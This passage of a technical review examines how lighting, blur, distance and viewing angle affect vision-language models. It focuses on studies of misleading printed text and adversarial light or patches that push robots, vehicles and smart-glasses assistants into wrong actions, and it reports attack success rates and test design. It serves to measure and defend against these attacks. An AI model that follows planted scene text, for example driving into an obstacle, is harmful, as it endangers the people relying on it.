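In *LCLA*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) tested how lighting affects a robot that drives to a named object. They first trained a controller that was given the exact positions of the goal and the obstacles. They then froze the controller and trained an adapter to turn camera images and written instructions into the internal signals the controller used. The adapter received image features from one of three encoders: CLIP, SigLIP or SigLIP2.

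Subedi and colleagues tested the robot in a simulated room that it had not seen in training. They changed either the overall light or the camera height, and the table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Condition | CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 62.5 | 77.1 | 80.5 |
| Very low light | 53.8 | 64.6 | 70.9 |
| Low light | 63.9 | 71.3 | 78.5 |
| High light | 59.6 | 71.9 | 84.8 |
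| Very high light | 61.3 | 75.0 | 81.4 |
| Camera 20 cm lower | 56.4 | 65.4 | 79.7 |
| Camera 20 cm higher | 57.4 | 72.4 | 82.2 |

Very low light was the worst condition for all three encoders and lowered their success rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. With 12 goals and 30 runs per goal, a success rate has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so most of the other lighting differences could be due to chance.

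Subedi and colleagues conclude that stronger encoders cope better with changes in both lighting and viewpoint. The table supports this for camera height but not for very low light. Changing the camera height hardly affected SigLIP2 but lowered CLIP's success rate by 5 to 6 points, while very low light lowered SigLIP2's by 10 points and CLIP's by 9. SigLIP2 still had the highest success rate in very low light because its baseline was higher.

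The adapter's training images included random changes in colour, contrast, blur and noise, which may have made all three versions more robust than an ordinary robot. The light levels are also named but not given in lux, so readers can't match "very low" to the lighting in a real room.

### Reading in poor light

In *CC-OCR v2*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 7,093 document images by ten factors, including image quality and lighting, and compared six leading models across them. Most models did worse on blurred and low-resolution images. Shadows and other lighting faults also noticeably affected scores, and had more effect than whether an image was a photograph, a scan or a screenshot.

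This evidence comes from a small part of the test, since about 82.5% of the images have no lighting or screen problem and 91.5% are clear. The scores are also plain averages over different documents. Qwen3.7-Plus, the best model overall, scored 86 on books and 72 on receipts. If people photograph receipts in worse light than books, part of the apparent effect of lighting is due to the type of document. The recaptured pages that Cui and colleagues used avoid this problem. On those pages, difficult lighting lowered GPT-5.2's score by only 3.5 points and did not lower Gemini 3 Pro's.

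*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, by Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), includes a pilot study with the most useful results for separating the effects of darkness and blur. They edited the images for 100 questions that required both reading and reasoning, using 18 kinds of damage at four strengths each. They set the strengths so that each kind of damage changed the image's appearance by a similar amount according to LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual difference. The table gives the share of original accuracy lost, averaged across six models and all four strengths.

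| Change to the image | Accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 4.4 |
| Darkening | 5.8 |
| Photon noise | 9.1 |
| Glare | 11.6 |
| Out of focus | 26.9 |
| Motion blur | 29.2 |
| Blur as if through textured glass | 44.5 |

Motion blur reduced accuracy five times as much as darkening did. The smaller figures are imprecise, since accuracy rose in 6 of the 18 steps from one strength of darkening to the next. The comparison also matches faults by how different the images look, which does not reflect how often each fault occurs in real photos. But the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the accuracy lost in a dark room is due to blur in the photo rather than darkness.

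Cheng and colleagues' full test of 812 questions covers only five kinds of image damage and leaves out darkening, contrast and glare. One of the five, "color shift", moves the red, green and blue channels of the image a few pixels apart, which puts fringes on letters and lines but does not simulate coloured light.

They also tested GPT-5.1 on images with two faults at once. Pixelation and simulated snow together lowered its score by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate losses, while some other pairs lowered it by less than the sum. A photo taken in a dark room combines noise, blur and low contrast, so testing each fault alone can't predict the total loss.

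### Average light and the worst light

A user wants to know how often a model fails in the light of an ordinary day. Someone worried about an attack wants to know whether any plausible light makes it fail. Let $e_i(\lambda)$ be 1 if the model gets image $i$ wrong under lighting $\lambda$ and 0 if it gets it right. Over $n$ images, the two error rates are

$$E_{\text{average}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\lambda\sim D}\big[e_i(\lambda)\big] \qquad E_{\text{worst}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}e_i(\lambda)$$

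where $D$ describes how often each kind of light occurs and $\Lambda$ is the set of lights the tester considers plausible. The average depends on getting $D$ right, and the worst case depends on $\Lambda$ and on how hard the tester searches. A search that finds no harmful light does not prove that none exists.

The worst-case formula uses a different light for each image. A single lamp lighting every object in a room would mislead a model less often, since the light that is worst for one object is rarely the worst for the rest.

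Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, measured something close to both rates. They used an image generator to relight 300 photographs of everyday objects, first with randomly placed lamps and then with lamps chosen by a search to reduce a CLIP model's confidence in the right label as much as possible. The search penalised images that looked too different from the original. Zhao and colleagues later edited their triangle of coloured light into the same photographs.

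The table gives accuracy in percent. The first four models are versions of CLIP and chose among 80 labels. The other six answered questions about the images.

| Model | Original photo | Random relighting | Worst relighting found | Worst triangle found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 71 | 46 | 29 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 81 | 64 | 23 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 93 | 84 | 36 |
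| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 67 | 51 | 11 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68 | 59 | 48 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64 | 50 | 43 | 26 |
| OpenFlamingo | 45 | 40 | 19 | 3 |
| BLIP-2, CLIP encoder | 63 | 48 | 38 | 6 |
| BLIP-2, EVA-CLIP encoder | 54 | 51 | 33 | 10 |
| InstructBLIP | 68 | 57 | 44 | 15 |

Random relighting, with no attacker choosing the light, accounts for about half of OpenCLIP's drop in accuracy and more than half of OpenAI CLIP's. The search could try up to 4,000 relit versions of each photo, yet OpenCLIP still labelled 46% of the photos correctly. Some photos must therefore be much more vulnerable to relighting than others, because that many attempts would have caused errors on nearly all of them if they were equally vulnerable.

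It is less certain that these lights are plausible. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how natural the images looked on a four-point scale. The original photos scored 3.65, but even the randomly relit ones scored only 2.2 to 2.6. The generator redraws the whole picture, so it may have altered the objects as well as the light. Redrawing the photos under their original lighting would show how much redrawing alone lowers accuracy. Without that control, the accuracy losses may overstate the effect of light.

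### Tests with real light

Zhao and colleagues also projected their light onto real objects, filmed each scene for about 5 to 7 seconds with a phone on a tripod, and measured the share of frames that a CLIP model mislabelled. They report no distances, viewing angles or levels of room light. Room light matters a lot because bright surroundings overwhelm a projected pattern, as Liu and colleagues note of earlier attacks of this kind.

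Frames from a fixed-camera video are nearly identical, so a 90% success rate would mean that the attack was stable in that one scene, not that it would work in 90% of scenes. For captioning and question-answering models, Zhao and colleagues show frames chosen because the model made an error, so these examples show that such errors are possible but not how often they occur.

The digital results did not predict which models were most vulnerable in the filmed scenes. OpenAI CLIP was the easiest to mislead with edited images, and EVA-CLIP the hardest. In the filmed scenes, however, Zhao and colleagues list EVA-CLIP among the models with higher attack success rates and OpenAI CLIP among those with lower ones. With so few scenes, this could be chance, but it is a good reason not to rank models for real-world use by their digital scores.

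*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) reports that the most harmful simulated spotlight cut the success rate of OpenVLA, a model that controls robot arms, from 84.0% to 1.6% on one set of tasks. This result reveals little about the gap between average and worst-case lighting, because OpenVLA's success rate had already fallen to 4.4% under the ordinary lighting changes in *LIBERO-Plus*. A model that handles ordinary lighting changes better would be more suitable for that comparison.

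### From CLIP to current assistants

The two attack studies used CLIP and older assistants built on CLIP-style encoders. Current assistants usually receive more detailed images, have had far more training and can reason about what they see.

Even for the older assistants, the encoder's loss under relighting poorly predicted the loss of the assistant built on it. Under random relighting, OpenAI CLIP lost 26 points, but LLaVA-1.5, which uses that encoder, lost only 9. EVA-CLIP lost 5 points, while InstructBLIP, which is built on it, lost 11. The tasks differ, so the losses should not match exactly, but even their order is reversed. Liu and colleagues also chose the lights using the encoder alone, and a search that used the whole assistant's answers could find more damaging ones.

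Newer models share the general weakness. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 lost accuracy in the dark in *DarkQA*, and the encoder of a Qwen model encoded the same image differently under extreme brightness. The exact losses will probably differ from those of older models. CLIP's fall from 93% to 11% is a reason to test a current assistant with projected light, but it can't be used to estimate the result. Random relighting is an easy first check because it needs no search and the tester can use the same images for every model.

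### Choosing light levels and exposure

Light levels should differ by equal ratios, for the same reason as text sizes. Levels of 500, 100, 20, 4 and 0.8 lux range from a bright office to near moonlight. A tester who plans to claim that a product works down to 20 lux should also test at 4, to find out whether performance falls gradually or suddenly. Tests of attacks that use projected light should also include daylight of 10,000 lux or more, because the attack is likely to stop working there. At each level, the tester should try at least one lamp position behind the camera and one behind the target, since the target can appear evenly lit or as a silhouette at the same lux reading.

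Automatic exposure is the right setting for testing a claim about a product, because the product's users will have it on. But it makes failures harder to explain, because exposure time, amplification and noise reduction can all change between two photos. Fixed exposure keeps these constant but can produce photos far darker than the product would take. A sensible compromise is to run the whole test with automatic exposure and repeat a few light levels with fixed exposure.

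Simulated light is best for covering many conditions, but the final test should use real light. In *EgoNight*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used both, matching day and night videos of the same scenes and actions, some filmed and some computer-generated. They used the daytime video to improve the answers to questions about the night video, then checked all 3,658 question-answer pairs by hand. This produces reliable answers, but a tester should confirm that the night footage still contains the necessary detail, because a model could otherwise lose points for missing something the camera did not record.

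Testers can also imitate a dark room cheaply by putting a grey filter over a real camera's lens. The filter cuts the light by a known amount, so the camera has to lengthen its exposure or amplify the signal, as it would at night. The tester can still see, and the sign, the background and the shadows stay the same. However, the filter can't reproduce the colours and positions of real lamps at night.

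### Telling darkness from blur

If accuracy drops at the same light level where the exposure time jumps, the cause is probably motion blur rather than darkness. Another sign of blur is that the model reads one frame but fails on the next in the same light, because hand movement varies far more between frames than noise does. Sideways motion mostly damages upright strokes, so if a model misses the uprights of an H but detects its crossbar, the photo is probably blurred.

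To tell whether camera motion, noise or poor focus caused a failure in dim light, the tester can photograph the same sign at the same light level with the camera moving and then on a tripod. If the model reads only the tripod photos, there was enough light and motion caused the failure. If it fails on both, the tester can average 16 of the tripod photos, which cuts random noise to a quarter but doesn't correct poor focus. If the model can read the averaged photo, noise caused the failure. If it still can't, the tester can check a sharp black-and-white edge printed next to the sign. A wide grey band along that edge means the camera focused at the wrong distance, which cameras do more often in dim light.

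## Testing text placed in a scene to mislead a model

For an attack with printed text to succeed, the model must read the text and then follow it. The main tests in real scenes recorded only how often the whole attack succeeded. Their results still allow some conclusions about whether the models read the text, but asking the model one more question about each photo would have allowed many more.

### Measuring both steps on each photo

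For every photo, the tester holds two separate conversations with the model. In one, the model receives the product's normal prompt and an ordinary user question, and the tester notes whether it gives the attacker's answer. In the other, the tester asks what the text says. The letters in this table stand for the number of photos with each result:

| | Gave the attacker's answer | Did not |
|---|---|---|
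| Read the text | $a$ | $b$ |
| Did not read the text | $c$ | $d$ |

With $n$ photos in total, the share in which the model read the text, $\hat r$, and the share of those in which it also followed the text, $\hat q$, are

$$\hat r=\frac{a+b}{n}\qquad \hat q=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

and the attack success rate is $\hat r\,\hat q + c/n$.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 photos taken at 2 m and another 100 taken at 4 m. At 2 m, it reads the text in 96 photos and follows it in 29 of them. At 4 m, it reads the text in 60 photos and follows it in 18. It also gives the attacker's intended answer without reading the text in 1 photo at 2 m and 2 photos at 4 m, so the attack's success rate falls from 30% to 20%. At both distances, the model follows about 30% of the texts it reads. The extra distance therefore helped only by making the text harder to read, and a sharper camera could undo the benefit. If the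 model had still read 96 of the texts at 4 m but followed fewer of them, a sharper camera would change little.

A large $c$ may mean that the model makes the same mistake with no text in view, which testing it on a photo of the scene with a blank sheet will reveal. The model may also have read the text but failed the reading test, like the models in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* that carried out a command when asked to transcribe it. A random code in letters of the same size, photographed from the same spot, avoids this problem because it contains no instruction to follow.

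The tester should calculate $\hat q$ separately for each distance, angle and light level. Shi found that Qwen3-VL-8B could transcribe small text that it often failed to use in an answer, so a model can become less likely to follow text as distance increases, even when it can still transcribe it. At long range, the photos in which the model reads the text also tend to be the sharpest, so $\hat q$ reflects unusually good photos.

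Without a transcription test, the success rate still gives a minimum for how often the model read the text. A model that follows a text in 95% of photos must have read it in about 95% or more, provided it would rarely have given the same answer without the text. A low success rate doesn't show that the model failed to read the text, because it may have read every word without following it.

### Distance, angle and light on a ground vehicle

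Ling and colleagues tested six models on a small driverless vehicle with a camera, in an office, on one floor of a building and on an outdoor road. The vehicle sent its images to a server, where the model chose one of six actions, such as stopping or turning left. An attack again counted as successful if the attacker's target word appeared in the output. In the main test, the success rate ranged from 80% for Llama 3.2 90B to 98% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and both Gemini models.

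They then changed one condition at a time. These are the success rates, in percent, at five distances:

| Model | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 91 | 82 | 70 | 36 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98 | 96 | 77 | 69 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99 | 98 | 89 | 71 | 28 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 96 | 96 | 85 | 53 | 31 |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 92 | 89 | 76 | 59 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 81 | 67 | 50 | 36 | 5 |

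Attack success fell most steeply between 4 and 5 m for every model except Gemini 1 Pro, although the letters' apparent size shrinks by only a fifth over that distance. Such a drop would be expected if the models were reaching the limit of what they could read. If GPT-4o read all of the text at 1 m and followed the text it could read equally often at every distance, it read about 75% at 4 m and 39% at 5 m. An S-shaped curve through those two points predicts that it would read 50% at 4.7 m and 10% at 6.4 m. The curve also predicts 89% attack success at 3 m, somewhat above the 82% Ling and colleagues measured. A curve through two points is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the attack would not have stopped working abruptly just beyond the farthest distance tested.

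The results for viewing angle and time of day look quite different from each other:

| Model | 0° | 20° | 45° | 60° | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 90 | 69 | 12 | 98 | 98 | 95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 97 | 78 | 15 | 90 | 98 | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98 | 97 | 70 | 31 | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 99 | 99 | 71 | 9 | 98 | 93 | 91 |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 95 | 94 | 82 | 18 | 98 | 85 | 87 |
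| Llama 3.2 90B | 67 | 67 | 53 | 3 | 61 | 62 | 55 |

The results changed little at night. The photos were taken at 11 am, 6 pm and 9 pm, with no lux readings, so the night result can't be extended to a dark room. It does show that most of these models could read nearly all the text in whatever light there was at 9 pm.

Blur did more damage than darkness. Ling and colleagues drove the vehicle over smooth indoor floors, over brick and stone, and over uneven grass, which shook the camera. The success rate with GPT-4o fell from 93% on the smooth floors to 78% on brick and stone and 30% on grass, where no model exceeded 55%. Blur also did far more damage than darkness in the pilot study by Cheng and colleagues.

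The condition tables don't give the number of trials behind each percentage. They also omit the height of the letters in pixels, which readers would need to convert the distances to another camera. The tables have no row for the same scenes without the text. If the target word is one of the six actions, the model will sometimes choose it even without the text, so readers can't tell how often the text changed the model's choice.

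### Is the attack robust to viewpoint?

Ling and colleagues describe their attack as highly robust to changes in viewpoint in the real world. Their figures support this up to 20 degrees from head-on, where the attack's success rate fell by no more than 3 percentage points on any model. Success rates ranged from 53% to 82% across models at 45 degrees, and from 3% to 31% at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, the rate for every model was at least two thirds lower than it was head-on.

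Tests in two simulators, Embodied City (streets) and Habitat (indoor rooms), led to the same conclusion. The losses at 60 degrees were much smaller there for most models.

| Model | City, 45° | Habitat, 45° | Vehicle, 45° | City, 60° | Habitat, 60° | Vehicle, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 88 | 69 | 61 | 76 | 12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66 | 85 | 78 | 57 | 75 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23 | 65 | 70 | 18 | 32 | 31 |
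| Gemini 1 Pro | 71 | 73 | 71 | 52 | 65 | 9 |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 63 | 72 | 82 | 52 | 63 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 36 | 52 | 53 | 5 | 12 | 3 |

At 45 degrees, the simulators understated the vehicle's result about as often as they overstated it. A tester who compared them with reality only at that angle would have had some reason to trust them, and would then have overestimated GPT-4o's success at 60 degrees by a factor of five or six. Real photos used to check a simulation should therefore include the most extreme conditions.

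The most likely reason for the gap is letter size. The simulated text may have been larger, and large text can stay legible after losing half its width, unlike text already near the reading limit. Glare and poor focus on real paper could also have contributed. The task may have mattered too. The head-on rates for Embodied City almost exactly match that simulator's question-answering results, which suggests they came from question answering, whereas the vehicle was navigating. Testing head-on photos squeezed horizontally would help separate these causes.

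In simulation, a small reduction in the size of misleading text can make it much less effective. In Embodied City, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o 92% of the time when the sheet carrying the text filled 13% of the image, 84% at 5% and 8% at 3%. Shrinking the sheet from 13% to 3% of the image roughly halves the height of the letters, as doubling the distance would. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate fell from 72% to 22% when the sheet shrank from 13% to 9%, equivalent to moving only a fifth farther away.

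### One readability score, success from 3% to 97%

In the vehicle tests, the volunteers who rated readability from 1 to 5 gave three quite different conditions a 3:

| Condition rated 3 | Success across the six models (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 55 to 97 | 95 |
| 4 m away | 36 to 71 | 70 |
| 60 degrees | 3 to 31 | 12 |

Differences between models can't explain this spread, because GPT-4o's results alone cover most of it. Some conditions with lower ratings even had higher success. Volunteers rated the text 2 at 5 m, lower than at 60 degrees, but GPT-4o's success was three times as high at 5 m.

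Darkness and slant probably affect people and models differently. At night the letters keep their size and lose only brightness or contrast, which also troubled GPT-4o less than people in *DarkQA*. A slanted sign is probably harder for the model because the letters cover fewer pixels and the model may receive a smaller copy of the image than the volunteers saw, while people are used to reading signs from the side. GPT-4o may also have read the slanted text but given it less weight.

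The gap between human and machine reading can be even wider. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested six recent closed models on 300 images, each containing two overlapping texts that people could read, one in sharp outlines and one in soft shading. At 512 × 512 pixels, most of the models read the outlined text nearly as well as people did but almost never extracted all of the shaded text. At 64 × 64 pixels, neither people nor models could read the outlined text, but the models could read the shaded text. Shrinking an image can therefore change which text a model reads, as well as how much of it. A human rating of the full-size image would not reveal either effect.

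### Twelve models on smart glasses

Li and colleagues took more than 200 photos indoors with Meta smart glasses and gave them to twelve models. The photos covered six tasks, including finding an exit, judging whether the way ahead was safe and describing a person. GPT-5.2 decided whether each answer met the attacker's goal. These are the success rates in percent:

| Model | 1 m | 1.5 m | 2 m | 2.5 m | Bright | Dim | Front | 45° |
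|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 67 | 62 | 50 | 29 | 55 | 48 | 61 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 47 | 43 | 29 | 48 | 39 | 44 | 41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40 | 31 | 31 | 30 | 36 | 34 | 37 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29 | 33 | 21 | 17 | 30 | 23 | 27 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26 | 31 | 29 | 14 | 27 | 25 | 26 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 24 | 5 | 0 | 18 | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 24 | 22 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 23 | 21 | 20 |
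| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Distance had a larger effect than lighting or viewing angle. Qwen3-VL-235B's rate more than halved between 1 and 2.5 m, while dim light and a 45-degree view each lowered it by less than 10 points. At 1 m, the choice of model made an even larger difference than distance did.

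Li and colleagues tested angles only up to 45 degrees, so the small effect of angle they found doesn't contradict the collapse on the vehicle. They also give no lux figure for "dim". Most of their percentages for distance are multiples of 1/42, which suggests 42 photos at each distance. If so, one photo changes a rate by more than 2 points, and the small rises with distance for some models are probably noise.

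Success rates also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In bright photos taken within 2 m, Qwen3-VL-235B gave the attacker's answer every time when it analysed a scene, gave the direction of an exit or judged safety. It must therefore have read the text in all of those photos. When it described an event, the attack succeeded only 8% of the time. If the text in the event photos was about as legible, most of the failures came from the second step, where the model read the text but did not follow it. Success against Gemini 3 Flash also depended on the task, at 92% when it described a person and 0% when it judged safety.

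Misleading text had an average success rate of 9% against Claude Sonnet 4 in bright light, but the rate was 62% on the safety question, 31% on scene analysis and zero on the other four tasks. A visually impaired person who asks their glasses about stairs depends on the safety task, where the model did worst, so a single average would be a poor basis for choosing a model for those glasses.

A transcription test would be most informative at 2 and 2.5 m, where GPT-4o and both Claude models fell to 5% or less. They may have been unable to read the text at those distances. If so, a newer model might well read it in the same photos.

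### Letter size on a computer-drawn page

A test without a camera shows the two steps more clearly. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) rendered 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white 1024 × 1024-pixel images, at twelve type sizes. They told each model to follow the instructions in the image and counted a success when GPT-4o judged that it had complied. The last row gives the results for the same requests typed as ordinary text.

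| Type size (pixels) | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 18.8 | 75.5 | 42.7 |
| 20 | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| 28 | 5.7 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 46.0 |
| Typed text | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |

Success rises steeply up to 10 pixels and then stays almost flat, although the letters nearly triple in size. The steep rise is probably due to the models becoming able to read the text. In a font with Arial's proportions, the capitals are about 4 pixels tall in the first row and 7 in the third, close to the smallest letters models can read on eye charts. Above that size, the models can presumably read everything, and the success rate reflects how often each one follows the text. Larger letters would not make GPT-4o more likely to follow it, and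 Mistral Large 3's 75% success rate is ten times GPT-4o's with the same images.

This gives a rough estimate of how well each model reads small text, which no one measured. With 6-pixel text, Qwen3-VL-4B's success is about half its level at larger sizes, while GPT-4o's is about a twentieth of its own. If each model's tendency to follow text it can read doesn't depend on text size, Qwen3-VL-4B could read far more of the 6-pixel text than GPT-4o. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI's published rule for GPT-4o would shrink these images to 768 × 768 pixels before the model receives them.

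Balakrishnan and colleagues also damaged the images with 20-pixel type:

| Change | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| Contrast halved | 7.6 | 14.9 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Moderate blur | 5.5 | 14.9 | 73.5 | 38.3 |
| Heavy blur | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |
| Rotated 30 degrees | 6.1 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| Rotated 90 degrees | 4.8 | 9.2 | 39.9 | 18.2 |

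The undamaged images had the same type size as the images in the fifth row of the previous table, but Qwen's rate differs by 5 points between the two sets. So a difference of that size elsewhere in these results is weak evidence of a real effect.

Heavy blur affected success far more than low contrast, which had little effect. In-plane rotation roughly halved success for three of the models. At 30 degrees, the success rate fell by 54% of its original value for Claude, 49% for Mistral and 43% for Qwen, although the paper describes Claude as less affected by rotation than the other two. The rate for GPT-4o did not fall, but it was too low to begin with for a drop to show clearly. The rotation itself seems to be responsible for the losses, because turning a square image by 90 degrees gave similar results without cropping or shrinking the text, which could explain part of the loss at 30 degrees.

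The study suggests that success might be predicted from the distance between two vectors, which an encoder produces from the image and the typed words. Success tends to be higher when the distance is smaller, with correlations between -0.71 and -0.93 across the twelve text sizes, depending on the encoder and the model. Much of that correlation must come from the few smallest sizes, since success hardly changes above 10 pixels. The distance also can't explain why some models follow the text more often than others, since the same images, with the same distances, produced 8% success on GPT-4o and 74% on Mistral. Asking the model to transcribe the text is a more direct check of legibility.

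### A robot vehicle with an obstacle ahead

In *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues also tested printed text on a small robotic vehicle. A second vehicle stood directly in front of it, so the right command was to stop. The attack succeeded if the model's command was to proceed. The researchers photographed the scene with the second vehicle in different positions and under different lighting, with two arrangements of the text.

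Unlike the other two camera studies, this one reports how often the error occurred without the attack. GPT-4o wrongly said to proceed in 4% of photos without the text and in 88% and 93% with it. For InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model, the rate was 17% without the text and 54% and 42% with it. A simple correction estimates how many otherwise correct answers the text changed:

$$\text{net effect}=\frac{s_1-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

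Here $s_1$ is the error rate with the text and $s_0$ the rate without it. The formula assumes that the text never prevents an error. It gives 87% for GPT-4o in the first arrangement and 45% for InternVL. The correction makes little difference for GPT-4o, but the uncorrected 54% would clearly overstate the effect on InternVL.

The published rates combine all positions and light levels, so they can't show where the attack would stop working. The models' explanations give some evidence of whether they read the text. In one example, GPT-4o quoted the text, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, and still told the vehicle to proceed. It had plainly read the text and recognised the danger, so the failure was in its choice of action. A tester can collect such explanations without extra work, but a model that doesn't mention the text may still have read it.

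In a simulation of a drone choosing between two roofs, the drone always landed on the safe roof when the misleading text was absent, but went to the unsafe one in 92% of runs when the text was present. The camera moved throughout, so this tests a changing view better than single photos do. In another simulation, attacks designed for one image each succeeded 84% of the time on those images and 48% on new ones. A success rate measured on the images used to design an attack can therefore be much higher than the rate from a new camera position.

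### Why GPT-4o scores 6% in one study and 93% in another

All four studies tested GPT-4o, which makes it easy to see how much the test itself matters.

| Study | Situation | What counts as success | GPT-4o's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Vehicle choosing one of six actions | The target word appears | 93% at 1 m |
| Li and colleagues | Smart glasses, six tasks | The answer meets the attacker's goal, according to GPT-5.2 | 26% at 1 m |
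| Burbano and colleagues | Vehicle facing an obstacle | The model says to proceed | 88% and 93% |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Text on a blank page | The model complies with a harmful request | 6% to 8% at 10 pixels or more |

Differences between the tests can explain these different rates. A model that chooses from a short list of actions can do what the attacker wants with a single word, while a model that writes a free description can report the text without following it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests but not to ignore signs, and an instruction to turn left is not harmful in itself. In the blank-page test, the user also asked the model to follow the image, so the text didn't conflict with the user's request.

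The camera tests also differ in letter size, resolution and lighting. Attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded 82% of the time at 3 m on the vehicle but never at 2.5 m on the glasses. Even at similar distances, the letters may have covered very different numbers of pixels in the two studies. The same model name may also refer to different versions, because Ling and colleagues called some models through names ending in "latest", and a provider can change the version behind such a name.

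Dividing each rate by the rate under the best condition removes some of these differences. At 45 degrees, the attack success rate against GPT-4o was 74% of the head-on rate for the vehicle and 70% for the glasses. These figures are encouragingly close, though the one for the glasses probably rests on fewer than 25 successful attacks in all. The same method fails for distance. At 2 m, the success rate against GPT-4o was 98% of the one-metre rate for the vehicle but only 18% for the glasses. It would make more sense to compare results by the height of the letters in the image the model received, but neither study's condition table includes that height.

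### Models released in late 2026

The newest models in these four studies are from the generation of Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3. Vohra and Xu's reading tests covered later models, so the evidence on whether models can read text in a scene is more current than the evidence on whether they follow it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced further improvements in vision in November.

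Developers test new models for prompt injection, mostly in software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by the security company Gray Swan with 1,810 attacks hidden in material a model comes across while coding, using tools or operating a computer. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates aren't comparable with a success rate per photo because they cover 15 attempts. The system card also reports image tests, which use disallowed requests that combine text and pictures, but neither set of tests involves a sign in front of a camera.

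GPT-6 Astra's resistance to commands hidden in documents may carry over to signs. If so, it would rarely follow a hostile notice, even from a distance at which GPT-4o couldn't have read it. But a model can learn to ignore hidden commands because they are usually out of place, whereas following a sign is often the right thing to do. An assistant that ignored a notice about a closed staircase would be less safe. The model therefore has to judge whether a notice is genuine, and training against commands in documents may not teach it to do that.

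Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, reports on RoboSpoof, a set of robot tests by Robocurve in which none of five systems fully resisted visual tricks. The article is filed under Gemini, Claude and GPT-6. Its headline example, a smudge on the camera that leads a robot to grab a knife, involves no reading, so the result can't be used to estimate how often these systems follow printed text.

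Teams that kept their original photos could fill much of the gap without rebuilding any scenes. They could send the same images to each new model, once with the user's question and once with a request to transcribe the text. But if the original camera recorded too few pixels for anyone to read a distant sign, tests on those photos will understate how far away the new model could read it through a better camera.

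## Testing printed patterns in real scenes

A tester can check whether a model can read a notice by asking it to transcribe the text, but an adversarial patch has no text to transcribe. When a patch fails, asking the model more questions cannot show whether the camera failed to capture the pattern or the model resisted it. Testers have to compare the patch with harmless patterns of the same size and vary the view to find where the patch's effect begins and ends.

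### What distance does to a pattern

A patch works because particular colours in a particular arrangement push the model towards an error, so anything that alters either can weaken it. Printers and cameras shift colours slightly, and neighbouring colours blend together at a distance. Text, by contrast, keeps its meaning in any ink, typeface or size as long as the letters are legible.

A sheet 20 cm wide might carry a pattern of 300 × 300 coloured cells. In the earlier example of a photo sent to Claude, the sheet is 63 pixels wide at 5 m, so each pixel blends about 23 cells into one colour. At 10 m, each pixel blends about 90. Neighbouring red and green cells turn brown, so the model receives a different pattern from the computed one.

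Some patches don't depend on such fine detail. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that a simulated robot controlled by the model OpenVLA failed 81% of its tasks with a patch in view. Blurring the images slightly or compressing them as JPEGs only lowered the failure rate to about 80%. A patch's size in pixels therefore can't predict its effect the way cap height predicts whether a model can read a word.

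### The dispute of 2017

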